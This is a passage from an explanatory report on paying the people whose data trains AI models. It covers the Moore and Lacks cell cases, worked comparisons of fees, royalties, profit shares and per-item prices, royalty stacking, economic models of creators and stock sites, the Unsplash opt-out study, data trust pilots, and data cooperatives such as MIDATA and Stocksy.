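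The university patented the cell line in 1984. Genetics Institute gave Golde 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. Moore sued for a share of the proceeds. The case reached the court before any trial, so the judges took his account as true and decided only whether it gave him a legal claim.

The court ruled that Moore could sue Golde for failing to tell him about the research and the financial interest, but that he didn't own the cells once they left his body. The majority's reasons overlap with several of the arguments about data. It held that the patented cell line was the product of the researchers' inventive effort and legally distinct from Moore's own cells, which is close to the developer's case. It also reasoned that although Moore's cells made unusually large amounts of certain proteins that regulate the immune system, the genes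 for those proteins are the same in everyone, so he had no special claim to them. Its third reason was about incentives, since it worried that researchers would avoid stored samples if using one could expose them to a lawsuit over its origin.

Moore's case was somewhere between those of the two patients with scans. His cells were hard to replace, like a rare-disease patient's scan, but what the researchers learned from them was general. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, thought it unfair that everyone involved could profit except Moore, without whom there would have been no cell line. He also objected that the remedy the majority left, a right to information, lets a patient refuse but not agree in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Consent rules for health data have much the same limitation.

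In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her, and she died later that year. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells that scientists could keep growing indefinitely. Researchers used them to test the polio vaccine and in a great deal of later research, and companies still sell them.

Her family's complaints have been about exposure as well as money. In 2013, scientists published the genome of a HeLa line without asking the family, although it could reveal things about her living descendants. The US National Institutes of Health then agreed to control access to the data and include family members in the group that reviews requests. The family gained a say but no payment, which is closer to Viljoen's idea of a share than to the labour-market one.

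In 2021 the estate of Henrietta Lacks sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier, for *unjust enrichment*, meaning that the company had profited unfairly at someone else's expense. Thermo Fisher hadn't taken her cells itself and argued that the claim came too late. The two sides settled in 2023 on confidential terms, and the estate has since sued other companies. The settlement shows that a claim can be worth something to a family more than seventy years after a doctor took the sample, but it isn't a legal precedent because no court decided whether Thermo Fisher owed the estate anything.

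## How the form of payment changes what gets trained

Suppose everyone agreed that a model's contributors should receive £3 million. The developer could still pay it in several ways, and the choice would affect who can build the model, how good it becomes and how much data it learns from. Four effects are worth checking for any way of paying, and for any trust, levy or other arrangement that handles the money:

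- *Use of existing data*: how much of the data already in archives developers train on, and how much work they put into the results.
- *Supply of new data*: whether people go on making, labelling and sharing data.
- *Entry*: which developers can afford to take part.
- *Money to contributors*: how much reaches the people behind the data, after data holders and administrators take their share.

The effects often conflict. For example, free data is best for use and market entry, but it gives contributors nothing and may discourage them from supplying more.

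### Fees and royalties

Suppose a company wants to train a diagnostic tool on a hospital's archive. The tool costs £6 million to build and has an equal chance of bringing in £20 million or nothing. Expected revenue is £10 million, which leaves £4 million to divide. Under each contract below, the hospital receives an average of £3 million and the company keeps an average of £1 million.

| Contract | Company spends before launch | Company's result if the tool fails | Company's result if it succeeds | Does a £2m improvement that adds £2.5m go ahead? |
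|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront fee of £3m | £9m | −£9m | +£11m | Yes |
| 30% of revenue | £6m | −£6m | +£8m | No |
| £1.5m upfront and 15% of revenue | £7.5m | −£7.5m | +£9.5m | Yes |
| 43% of profit | £6m | −£6m | +£8m | Yes |
| £6m, due only if revenue reaches £20m | £6m | −£6m | +£8m | Yes |

In the last column, the company thinks of an improvement after the tool goes on sale that would cost £2 million and add £2.5 million in revenue. Under the upfront fee, the company keeps all the extra revenue and gains £0.5 million. Under the 30% royalty, it keeps only £1.75 million, which doesn't cover the cost, so it leaves the tool as it is. Patients miss out on a better tool and the hospital on £0.75 million in royalties. In general, an improvement is profitable for the company only if it adds more revenue than its cost divided by (1 − royalty rate), or £2.86 million here. A levy on revenue has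 the same effect.

The improvement could still go ahead if the hospital accepted 20% or less of the extra revenue. Such a deal is easy to arrange with one hospital but much harder with thousands of photographers.

The fee requires the company to find £9 million before it earns anything, and the company loses all of it if the tool fails. A start-up that can raise only £7 million is shut out. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that, even at modest rates, only the wealthiest companies could pay the creators of a language model's training data upfront, and suggests royalties as an alternative. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) models royalties as a contract for buyers who are short of cash or unsure how their model will turn out.

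A royalty moves some of the risk to the contributors, who in this example get nothing half the time. A hospital with twenty such contracts can bear that risk more easily than a photographer with one.

Both the fee and the royalty will stop some projects that would have gone ahead with free data. With no payment, the company would try the project if its chance of success were above 30%. The fee raises that minimum to 45%, and the royalty to about 43%.

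Royalties are easiest to pay where someone already runs a royalty system. According to *Dream machine*, Getty Images pays its contributors for AI through its existing system, and Stability AI's music deals with Universal and Warner are meant to use the record companies' systems. The terms for individual musicians are still unsettled. Some NHS trusts have accepted royalties in return for access to patients' records.

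A royalty also needs a clear definition of revenue. If the company sells the tool as part of a £100,000 software package, it can claim that the tool accounts for £5,000 or £50,000 of the price.

### Profits, shares and free use

A share of profit avoids the faults of both the fee and the royalty. The company pays nothing in advance, and it always gains from an improvement that earns more than it costs. If revenue is £20 million and costs are £6 million, a 43% share of the £14 million profit is about £6 million.

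But someone has to check the costs as well as the revenue. If the company charged £5 million of its general computing bill to the tool, the profit would fall to £9 million and the hospital's payment to £3.9 million. Film studios are notorious for this kind of accounting. Winston Groom, who wrote the novel *Forrest Gump*, was due 3% of the film's net profits, but the studio's accounts showed a loss on a film that had taken more than $600 million at the box office. An AI developer that spends heavily on its next model may report no profit for years even if its accounts are honest.

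Contributors can also take shares in the company (*equity*). Suppose a start-up sells 60% of its shares to investors for the £6 million it needs, gives the hospital 30% and leaves the founders with 10%. If the tool succeeds, the hospital's shares are worth £6 million, the same as a 30% royalty. Unlike with a royalty, the hospital also bears 30% of any later costs through its shares. The improvement would still add £150,000 to the value of those shares, so the founders, the investors and the hospital would all want it.

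Equity works best when the company has one main product. In a company with a hundred products, the share price hardly reflects what one archive contributed. The company can also issue more shares, which shrinks the hospital's percentage, and the hospital may have to wait years before it can sell. A hospital that owns shares in the maker of a diagnostic tool also has a reason to buy that tool even when a rival's is better. John Moore's doctor had a similar conflict of interest when he held shares in the company developing Moore's cell line.

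Free or discounted use of a model costs the developer little, because many customers can use the same trained model. A licence worth £300,000 a year to a hospital might cost the developer £20,000 in computing. But the hospital can't use a licence to pay nurses, and it may come to depend on the product. News Corp receives credits for using OpenAI's models as well as cash. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that payments like this tie publishers to the developer, since switching gets harder once a publisher has built the models into its own systems.

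### A price for every item

A price per picture, book or scan is simple to audit and rewards people for making more of them. It also gives the developer a reason to use fewer.

Suppose a model's revenue is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.06, the exponent that Jones and Tonetti use. The developer keeps buying data until one more item adds no more revenue than it costs:

0.06 × revenue ÷ number of items = price per item

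The developer spends 6% of its revenue on data, whatever the price. If it earns £20 million from a model trained on 10 million pictures, it pays £1.2 million for them, or 12p each.

If the price doubles to 24p, the developer buys slightly less than half as many pictures, about 4.8 million. Its revenue falls by only 4%, to £19.1 million, so contributors as a group receive 6% of a slightly smaller sum. The photographers whose pictures it still buys earn twice as much per picture, and the rest earn nothing.

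The effect of a price per picture depends heavily on how fast revenue grows with the number of pictures. If revenue is proportional to that number raised to the power 0.3, contributors would receive 30% of revenue, and doubling the price would cut revenue by about 26%. Whatever the exponent, contributors as a group receive less when the price rises, as long as the developer can buy as few pictures as it likes. A single fee for the whole archive avoids this, because the developer has no reason to leave any of it out.

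For work that people have yet to make, the price also has to cover the effort. Dai and colleagues show that a price per unit can't both do this and leave the developer a reasonable profit. In the simple case described earlier, where a unit of effort is worth £1 to the developer, the developer pays 50p per unit and gets half a unit. The developer makes 25p, and the creator makes 12.5p after costs. Only a price of £1 would get the ideal whole unit, and that would leave the developer no profit.

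Dai and colleagues propose a body that negotiates a price per unit and a fixed sum on behalf of all the creators. In this case the price would be £1, and the creator would hand back a fixed 25p if the two sides had equal bargaining power. Each side would make 25p, which is the same as before for the developer and twice as much for the creator. The scheme assumes that the body knows how original each creator is and what their work costs them.

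In Dai and colleagues' model, paying everyone the same price causes another problem. Ordinary creators rely on AI tools, so their work becomes more alike as the tools improve, until more of it hardly helps the developer. If the developer can't pick out the original work when it buys in bulk, it offers one price based on the average. With nine ordinary creators for every original one, that price may be no more than a tenth of what original work is worth. Original creators with better options leave, and the AI model reaches a limit that no amount of ordinary work can raise. The researchers call this the "curse of precision". They acknowledge that the developer wouldn't lose original creators if it could pay them a separate price.

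### When many owners must agree

In the hospital example, a royalty of 40% would use up the £4 million left after costs. If the company needed data from ten hospitals and each asked for 5%, the royalties would total 50% and the company would abandon the project, even though no single request looked unreasonable. This is called *royalty stacking*.

Stacking can hurt the owners as well as the developer. Suppose there are 100 possible projects, with values spread evenly from nothing to £10 million before the developer pays for data. A single owner of all the data would earn the most by charging £5 million per project. About 50 projects would go ahead, bringing in £250 million. If nine owners each held a part that every project needs, each would do best to charge £1 million, given what the others charge, for a total of £9 million. Only about ten projects would go ahead, and the nine owners would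 share £90 million. Each owner ignores the income that the other eight lose when its price puts a developer off. If they sold through a single body, they would charge less in total and earn more.

An owner can also *hold out*, refusing to sign until everyone else has. If nine of the ten hospitals have settled for £0.3 million each, £1.3 million of the £4 million is left, and the tenth can ask for nearly all of it. Since every hospital would like to be the tenth, the talks may never finish. An owner the company overlooked may have even more bargaining power after training if a court could order the company to withdraw the model, because the company might pay almost the full cost of retraining to avoid having to retrain.

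Dai and colleagues list other reasons why deals like this fail, including unclear ownership and the work of negotiating with millions of people. But stacking and holding out depend on owners the developer can't replace. Fifty patients with a rare disease might be irreplaceable, but a developer can replace a photographer whose pictures resemble thousands of others.

### When the platform sets the price of the human work too

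A revenue share can also change the prices customers pay. In the model by Luo and colleagues from the first section, a stock site sells pictures by a stronger and a weaker photographer at one price, alongside images from an AI trained on both photographers' work. Customers' tastes are spread along a line with a photographer at each end, and customers value a picture less the further its style is from their taste. The AI images match every customer's taste exactly.

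Photographers receive a share of the revenue from their own pictures and pay a cost to stay on the site. A photographer who leaves withdraws her data, and if they all left, the AI images would earn nothing.

If the site doesn't pay for training, it trains on everyone's pictures as a condition of membership and keeps all the AI revenue. If it pays, photographers can opt out, and those who take part split a share of the AI revenue equally. The table applies the model's formulas to an example from Luo and colleagues, scaled to 100 customers, with a 30% share for photographers. The stronger photographer's pictures are worth up to £7, the weaker one's up to £4 and the AI image £5.50.

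| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | £2.75 | £3.51 | £6.25 |
| Price of an AI image | – | £5.50 | £5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 12.5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger photographer | 42.5 | 34.9 | 7.5 |
| Customers for AI images | – | 60.2 | 92.5 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | £5 | £0 | £71 |
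| Stronger photographer's income after costs | £26 | £28 | £81 |
| Site's profit | £106 | £429 | £389 |
| Customers' surplus | £98 | £62 | £3 |
| Total | £235 | £519 | £544 |

Without payment for training, the weaker photographer stays only if her sales cover her costs of about £5. If either photographer left, the site's profit would fall below the £106 it made before AI. So the site keeps the price of human pictures at £3.51, low enough for her to make the sales she needs.

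With the revenue share, she receives £76 from AI images and stays even if she sells nothing. The site no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human pictures to £6.25, and most customers switch to AI images even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. The site keeps £3.85 from each AI image, compared with £2.46 from a human picture at the old price.

Both photographers are much better off, though one has lost all her customers and the other most of hers. Customers' surplus almost disappears, but the total still rises by £25. The site makes £40 less, so it wouldn't choose to pay in this example. It would if the weaker photographer's costs were above about £8.45 and the stronger one's were higher in proportion, because protecting her sales would then cost the site more than sharing the AI revenue.

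As the AI improves, the site that pays for training raises the price of human pictures further. Once an AI image is as good as the stronger photographer's work, nobody buys human pictures on that site. On the site that doesn't pay, the photographers' sales stay the same however good the AI gets.

If the site paid each photographer according to her contribution to the AI's quality, about £21 would move from the weaker photographer to the stronger one, but prices and sales would stay the same. The weaker photographer would start selling again, however, if getting a good image out of the AI took customers more than about £3.60 worth of effort.

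The photographers' large gains depend on the 30% share, which the model fixes in advance and applies to both AI images and human pictures. At the prices in the last column, about 2% of the AI revenue would be enough to keep the weaker photographer on the site. At that share, she would earn nothing after costs, the same as without payment, and the stronger photographer would earn about £10, compared with £28 without payment. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of separate shares for AI images and human pictures to future research.

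The result also depends on photographers withdrawing their data when they leave. A site with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect photographers' sales, whether or not it paid them. The economic model holds photographers' quality fixed, so it can't show whether they would keep making good new pictures. It also requires one company to set the prices of both human and AI work. OpenAI pays News Corp for articles but doesn't set the price of its newspapers, so the argument doesn't apply to deals like that.

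### Training a competitor

Even creators who can refuse may find themselves agreeing to train an AI that takes their audience. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model a site whose AI competes with its creators for visitors and passes a share of the AI's revenue back to those who let it use their work. A creator does better by taking part if that share is larger than

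own content ÷ (own content + others' content + a × others' shared content)

where a measures how well the AI turns shared content into quality. Suppose a is 0.5 and everyone else takes part. A creator with 1% of the site's content will join for anything over 0.7% of the AI's revenue, while one with half the content will hold out for more than 40%. The large creator has more to lose, because its own content would make the competitor much stronger.

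Paying creators a share of the AI's revenue can leave them all worse off. Suppose there are twenty equal creators and the share is 10%. If none of them join, there is no AI and they keep all the revenue from visitors. But each creator gains a little by joining, whatever the others do, so they all join. The AI then attracts a third of the visitors, and the creators together end up with 70% of the revenue. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by confessing but would both do better if neither did.

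In the model, a higher share leads equal creators to put more into their work, which brings more visitors to the site. In simulations, a site with a stronger AI could get everyone to take part for a smaller share, but it earned most by paying a larger one, because creators otherwise cut back. The model assumes that only human work attracts visitors and that the AI learns only from what creators contribute. If the AI could learn elsewhere, refusing to contribute would protect creators less.

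*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) considers a publisher whose AI rival can hire experts to write replacement data. In its example, having experts replace everything costs 0.32, and the whole audience is worth 1. If the publisher shares nothing, the rival hires the experts and takes every reader. If the publisher shares 68% of its data, hiring experts is no longer worthwhile and the publisher keeps 32% of the readers. The publisher therefore shares, even though it has to pay the rival 0.1 per unit of data, because it ends up with 0.252 instead of nothing. The result depends on the rival having agreed to take whatever the publisher offers, and on expert data fully replacing the publisher's. A local newspaper with reporters at every council meeting would be harder to replace.

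### What contributors did when training began

The best evidence on how contributors react comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020 it released 25,000 of its pictures as a dataset for training AI, without paying the photographers or letting them opt out. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert and colleagues, compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with similar photographers whose work wasn't. The two groups had behaved alike before the release.

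After the dataset's release, the photographers in it uploaded around 40% fewer new pictures and were more likely to leave the site altogether, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, the university of one of the researchers. The drop was larger among professionals and people with more pictures in the dataset, and it grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. The researchers estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new pictures on the site by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%.

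Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. Those in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which bars AI training on its pictures. They may have wanted the money, the ban, or both, so the study doesn't show whether payment alone would have kept them uploading. Their activity on Instagram didn't change significantly, which suggests that they hadn't just moved their pictures there. They may have taken just as many photographs but kept them private.

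Even if payment brought back the lost uploads, the developer would also pay for the 60% that came anyway, so each recovered picture would cost about two and a half times the price paid per picture.

People also stop contributing because AI has made their contributions less necessary. Dai and colleagues cite several studies that found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared. Paying for old answers would do little about that, because fewer people ask questions there. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, a theoretical paper from 2024, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about sites of this kind. In its model, the AI also contributes, which gives people more reason to make contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. The model assumes contributors want to improve a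 shared resource, which describes volunteers answering questions better than photographers trying to earn a living.

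## Data trusts

Most of the contracts in the previous section need someone to negotiate for contributors and check what the developer owes them. A data trust gives this job to trustees, who have a legal duty to put the beneficiaries' interests first. Lawyers and governments have been interested in the idea since about 2016, but the best-documented trials have produced plans rather than working trusts.

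### What goes into the trust

In an ordinary trust, one person (the *settlor*) transfers something valuable to another (the *trustee*), who must manage it for a third (the *beneficiary*). For example, a grandmother might transfer shares to a solicitor to hold for her grandchildren. The solicitor owes the grandchildren undivided loyalty. She can charge a fee if the terms allow it, but she can't make secret profits from her position, and a court can step in if she does.

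*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed that people place their data rights in trusts, including the EU rights to copy or delete their personal data or move it to another company. Independent trustees would use these rights to bargain with the companies that hold the data. The data could stay where it was. Contributors would be both settlors and beneficiaries, and if one of them sued, the trustees would have to show that they had acted properly.

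Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms. One might try to earn money for its members, another might support medical research, and a third might limit its members' exposure. Members could switch trusts, but leaving one can be difficult. Some records, such as those from a household's smart appliances, concern several people, so each trust would need a rule for separating each person's data. EU law also lets researchers refuse to delete data if doing so would seriously damage a study, and deleting a record doesn't undo any training already done on it.

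The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that promotes wider access to data, defines a data trust more loosely, as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Under this definition, the trust can be a company that works through contracts, its members can be organisations, and the data can be about parking spaces. This looser usage dates from the UK government review that popularised the term in 2017, which said a data trust was "not a legal entity or institution", as Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) point out in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*.

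The label can also reassure people more than it should. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "civic data trust" for a district of Toronto that it planned to fill with sensors. According to the Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme based in Cambridge, the plan did not address residents' concerns about surveillance, consent and oversight. The company later abandoned the whole project.

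A trust in the strict sense differs from its neighbours mainly in whom the decision-makers have to serve.

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Whom they must serve | What an unhappy contributor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust for its members | Trustees | The members, under the trust's terms | Go to court, or leave |
| Contract | Whoever signed it | Themselves | Sue, but usually only as one of the signatories |
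| Charity with an access committee | The committee, often mostly experts | The charity's public purpose | Complain to the regulator, or withdraw if the terms allow it |
| Cooperative | Members, or people they elect | The members | Vote, or leave |

A trust can resemble a cooperative, since its terms can require trustees to consult members as often as a cooperative would. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treated cooperatives and contracts as existing models, and trusts as a possible one that still needed testing.

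### Whether the law allows it

A legal report that the ODI commissioned in 2019 concluded that nobody could hold data in trust, because data is not property. English courts do generally refuse to treat information as property. But Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, by the legal scholar Ben McFarlane, argues that this doesn't matter, because a trustee holds a right. A solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account, for example, has only a right to payment from the bank, and holds that right in trust for the clients.

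A trustee can also hold a contractual right to use a database. In an example from Lau and colleagues, a phone company and a transport company give a trustee access to their records and share the profits from apps built on the combined data. Copyright is simpler still, because the law already lets a trustee hold it. A photographer who still controls the training rights to her pictures could put those rights in trust today.

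The patient's position is much weaker. EU law lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but the relevant article doesn't mention the rights to get a copy of their data, move it or have it deleted. Delacroix and Lawrence think legislators would have to act before trustees could use those rights, and McFarlane calls the possibility of transferring them "a big 'if'". A patient can already ask a solicitor to request a copy of their records, but the solicitor acts on the patient's instructions and doesn't hold the right.

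Even if patients could transfer these rights to trustees, the rights wouldn't give trustees much control over scans. The right to move data covers only data that a person provided and that the holder uses on the basis of consent or a contract, and hospitals usually rely on other legal grounds. Since these rights don't cover anonymised scans, a patients' trust could do little to stop the sale of an anonymised archive unless the hospital gave the trust control of access.

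### Members who disagree

Trustees have to be impartial between beneficiaries. Suppose 600 members of a trust want income from AI companies and 400 don't want any company to see their records. The trustees could license only the 600 members' data, but this could still reveal things about the other 400 because of the data externality.

A trust's terms can include detailed instructions for its trustees. Bunting and Lansdell (2019), in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, found that many data providers wanted to control exactly how others used their data. But nobody can foresee every use, so trustees need some discretion, especially to protect smaller or weaker members. Bunting and Lansdell recommend organised discussions among everyone affected, which take time and money.

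Letting people with different views form separate trusts would be simpler, but it could destroy their bargaining power. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical people, a single body could charge 499.5. If two trusts had 500 members each, the buyer could learn almost everything about one trust's members from the other's data. Each trust could then charge only about 0.25, so the total would fall to about 0.5. The drop would be less extreme with real people, who differ from one another, but the choice between trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence want would still weaken the collective bargaining power they also want. Trusts could avoid this by bargaining jointly, if competition law allowed it.

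### Six pilots

The ODI ran three pilots with partners between December 2018 and March 2019. The Data Trusts Initiative announced three more in 2022.

| Pilot | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal wildlife trade | Share pictures and shipping invoices to train software that helps border officers spot illegal animal products | Recommendations; the partners then looked for money to set up a trust |
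| Food waste | Help manufacturers and retailers measure waste in the same way | No clear evidence that the benefits of a trust would exceed its costs |
| Greenwich, London | Share data on parking, electric-car charging and heating in social housing | Recommendations for designing a London data trust |
| Brixham, Devon | Give people in a fishing town more say over their data | Work still under way in January 2023 |
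| Born in Scotland | Give families in a study of pregnancy and childhood a say over research data | A blog, an animation and an infographic |
| General practice, England | Find out whether a trust would persuade people who had opted out to share their medical records | Surveys, interviews and a design for a charity |

None of the 2019 pilots had a working trust when the programme ended, so there was no income to share. Bunting and Lansdell thought that none of the three had yet settled what its trust was for, and that they had risked putting technical development before that question. Work on food data continued, and the Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021) set out a legal design that used company structures and contracts.

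The later pilots came closer to the bottom-up model because they started with people rather than organisations' databases. ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative* reports that a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the programme. Devaney (2023) gives the Brixham pilot's aim but mentions no trustees, dataset or income. The Scottish outputs in the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* explain what a data trust is and how one might work in health research, but don't include a trust deed or report any payments.

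The general practice pilot grew out of a dispute. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then managed health data in England, announced that it would collect patients' records from family doctors unless the patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, with no data trust to represent them, and the agency paused the plan.

In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), Sarah Devaney's team examined why people had opted out of sharing their health data, using survey answers from 184 patients and 86 family doctors, 18 interviews, and two focus groups with 22 people in all. Participants mostly supported medical research but distrusted private companies, and wanted the NHS to share in any gains. Many were unusually well informed about healthcare, so the results may not represent patients in general.

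The researchers proposed a charity but did not try to create a working trust. Its members, who could include patients and doctors, would have the power to appoint and remove trustees. Committees would decide who got access, and the fees, which could be higher for companies, would fund the database's maintenance. Individual patients would receive nothing. The beneficiaries would be the general public, so patients who shared their records would have no greater claim on the trustees than those who refused.

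*What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* (Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods, 2021) describes a working trust-like body, the Michigan BioTrust, which manages dried blood spots that the state took from newborn babies. The state health department has a duty to use them for public health, and a panel of citizens and patient groups advises it. Milne and colleagues note that there is little information on how effective the panel has been. Unlike in the bottom-up proposal, the trustee is the public agency that already had the samples, not an independent body that parents chose.

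### Loyalty to members and benefits for others

The ODI's legal report also objected that trustees of an ordinary trust can't allow a socially useful use of data unless it benefits the trust's own beneficiaries. If a university wanted free access to scans to study a disease that no member had, the trustees might have to refuse, even though the access would leave members almost no worse off.

Loyalty to members could also make trustees behave like a monopolist. If trustees controlled the hospital archive in the earlier pricing example and had to earn as much as possible for their members from a single price, they would charge $500,000, which would exclude the smaller developer and the university spin-off.

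Trustees may lean towards refusal even when the terms leave them free to agree. A member harmed by a use they approve can sue them, but outsiders cannot sue over research they turn down, even if it would have helped thousands of them.

Members could reduce the problem by writing research into the trust's terms, as Delacroix and Lawrence suggest some trusts would do. A trust without individual beneficiaries could go further, though in England it would need a charitable purpose. Lau and colleagues argue that useful research counts as one if the public benefits and the trust spreads the knowledge. They cite a 1971 decision that publishing law reports is charitable even though the reports help lawyers earn a living, so a company would not automatically be denied access because it makes a profit. Delacroix and Lawrence also favour laws that could require every trust to share certain health data,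 which would limit members' control to benefit outsiders.

### Use, supply and entry

A trust most helps the *use of existing data* when many people hold rights that a developer needs. Trustees can give one permission in place of thousands, which avoids holdouts. Delacroix and Lawrence give the example of supermarket loyalty cards. Their records could help researchers study diet, but the cards' terms rarely provide for medical research. A trust could authorise that use in advance. But a hospital can often license its archive already, so a trust would add another step unless it brought back patients who had opted out.

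The effect of data trusts on the supply of new data is uncertain. According to Devaney, about three million people were withholding their NHS data by January 2023. The focus groups generally liked the idea of a trust, but that doesn't show that people who had opted out would opt back in. Photographers might respond to a trust that could refuse training on their behalf, since those in the Unsplash dataset were more likely than others to join a service that barred it.

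Standard terms would make *entry* easier for small developers that can't afford to negotiate with every data holder. But members' distrust of profit could make it harder. A trust that admitted only universities and the NHS would exclude start-ups as well as large companies, though either might build a diagnostic tool that patients need.

### Who pays the trustees

Trustees need lawyers, auditors, secure computers and probably insurance. Delacroix and Lawrence ask who would pay for the insurance, because a high legal standard does little for members if the trustee can't afford to compensate them. The Data Trusts Initiative lists long-term funding and the distribution of benefits among the problems data trusts still have to solve.

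These costs reduce the money that reaches contributors. Suppose a trust for the million patients in the lung-disease example cost $3 million a year to run. If it won them half of the tool's $20 million, each patient would receive $7 instead of $10. If it won only a tenth, the $2 million wouldn't cover the trust's costs.

Every source of funding also affects whom the trust serves. Membership fees would keep out people with little money, unless the trust waived them. Fees from developers give trustees a reason to approve requests, since they could lose part of their budget by refusing. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that public money could support default trusts, which would enrol people automatically but let them leave, as some pension schemes do. That would reach people who would never choose a trust, but patients who opted out in 2021 because they distrusted the government's plans might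 not trust trustees whom the government pays.

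## Data cooperatives and data unions

In a *data cooperative*, contributors own the organisation, pool their data and decide together how to use it. In a data trust, by contrast, trustees usually decide for contributors, who can sue or leave if they disagree. A *data union* bargains with outside buyers on behalf of many contributors. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes the first from the last by what each mainly needs, which is fair rules among members for a cooperative and good terms from buyers for a union.

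A group of patients could run a data cooperative for years without selling any records, but a data union needs a buyer to negotiate with. A union doesn't have to store data, since members can authorise it to negotiate for them. In practice the two overlap. When the European Commission proposed its Data Governance Act, it expected data cooperatives to help people negotiate terms before they consented, according to *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing*. Members can also be organisations, such as hospitals that jointly own a company to license their records.

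### From joining to leaving

MIDATA is a Swiss health data cooperative that university researchers co-founded in 2015. Swiss residents can open an account and deposit copies of records that a hospital or an app has collected about them. Only account holders who become members can vote, and membership cost 40 Swiss francs in the cooperative's early years. Members choose the board and the auditors and can change the articles of association, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*.

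MIDATA's members elect an ethics committee to review researchers' proposals instead of voting on each use of the data themselves. If the committee approves a proposal, each account holder decides whether to release their data to that project. An account holder can therefore refuse a study that everyone else supports, but MIDATA can't promise a buyer its whole collection.

Under MIDATA's articles, outside users pay the cooperative, not the account holders. MIDATA's *My Data* explains that any profit goes back into services, and compares the model to blood donation, which MIDATA thinks works best without financial incentives. Account holders can withdraw their data at any time. A cooperative that licensed data to developers would find this harder to offer, because buyers couldn't rely on a collection that members could leave at once. Making members wait until a licence expired would give them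 less control.

Stocksy United, a Canadian cooperative founded in 2013, sells its members' photographs to advertisers and publishers. It shows how photographers might share income, though it isn't strictly a data cooperative. Members propose ideas in an online forum, and an idea goes to the board once 10% of members vote for it, according to The Independent's *Stocksy United*. The board can approve it or put it to a full vote.

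Stocksy's photographers receive 50% to 75% of the price of their own pictures. In 2017 Stocksy paid them $5.7 million in royalties and $300,000 in dividends, according to Co-operatives First's *With growth on the horizon Stocksy United removes its membership cap* (2018), so about 95% of the money depended on what each photographer sold. If membership was at the cap of 1,000 artists then in place, the average member got about $5,700 in royalties and $300 as an owner.

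Voting gets harder as a cooperative grows. Mendonça and colleagues warn that members who disagree about privacy and money can reach deadlock, and that an elected council speeds up decisions but weakens each member's voice. In a cooperative of a million patients, a single vote would have little influence.

### The case for bargaining together

Without a union, the buyer can set the terms. Adobe, for example, set the size of its September 2026 Firefly bonus for photographers at its own discretion.

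Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that the problem goes well beyond low payments. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Writers and researchers have still been able to earn a living, partly because copyright and secrecy kept others from using their work freely, and partly because extracting anything useful from a mass of text took time and skill. AI removes much of the need for that time and skill, and makes it easier to use the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect, such as its facts.

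Vincent and colleagues expect producers to respond by making less information or keeping more of it secret. If everyone can analyse the same public information, whoever has the most capital to act on it gains the most. They call the extreme outcome a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors control most of the wealth and information. They propose instead that trusted representatives hold information for large groups and release it on agreed terms. These terms could set a payment, limit what developers do with a model, or require developers to report on its use.

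Vincent and colleagues don't measure any of these effects. They consider ordinary regulation insufficient, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But they also ask competition authorities for "safe harbor" rules that would let information producers bargain together, and companies powerful enough to block regulation might be able to block those rules too. They don't expect freely available models to solve the problem either, since people still need capital to profit from them.

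### What a union needs

A data strike only withholds data from future models, whereas a factory strike stops production the same day. A data strike also has little effect if only a few people take part. Shutterstock has reported that about 1% of its contributors opted out of data deals. Many of the others may not have known about the setting, or may have realised that one photographer's refusal would change nothing. The English patients who withheld their medical records in 2021 had much more effect, because so many acted at once.

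The buyer's next-best source also limits the price. Suppose a union's pictures would add £400,000 to a developer's profit before the developer pays the union, while commissioning similar pictures would add £300,000 after paying for them. The union can't get more than £100,000. Jia and colleagues describe proposals for coalitions that form around the needs of a particular training task, which would help people find others whose data is useful in combination with theirs. A few hundred photographers of alpine plants might have real bargaining power with the developer of a plant-identification app, while 10,000 photographers of sunsets would have very little.

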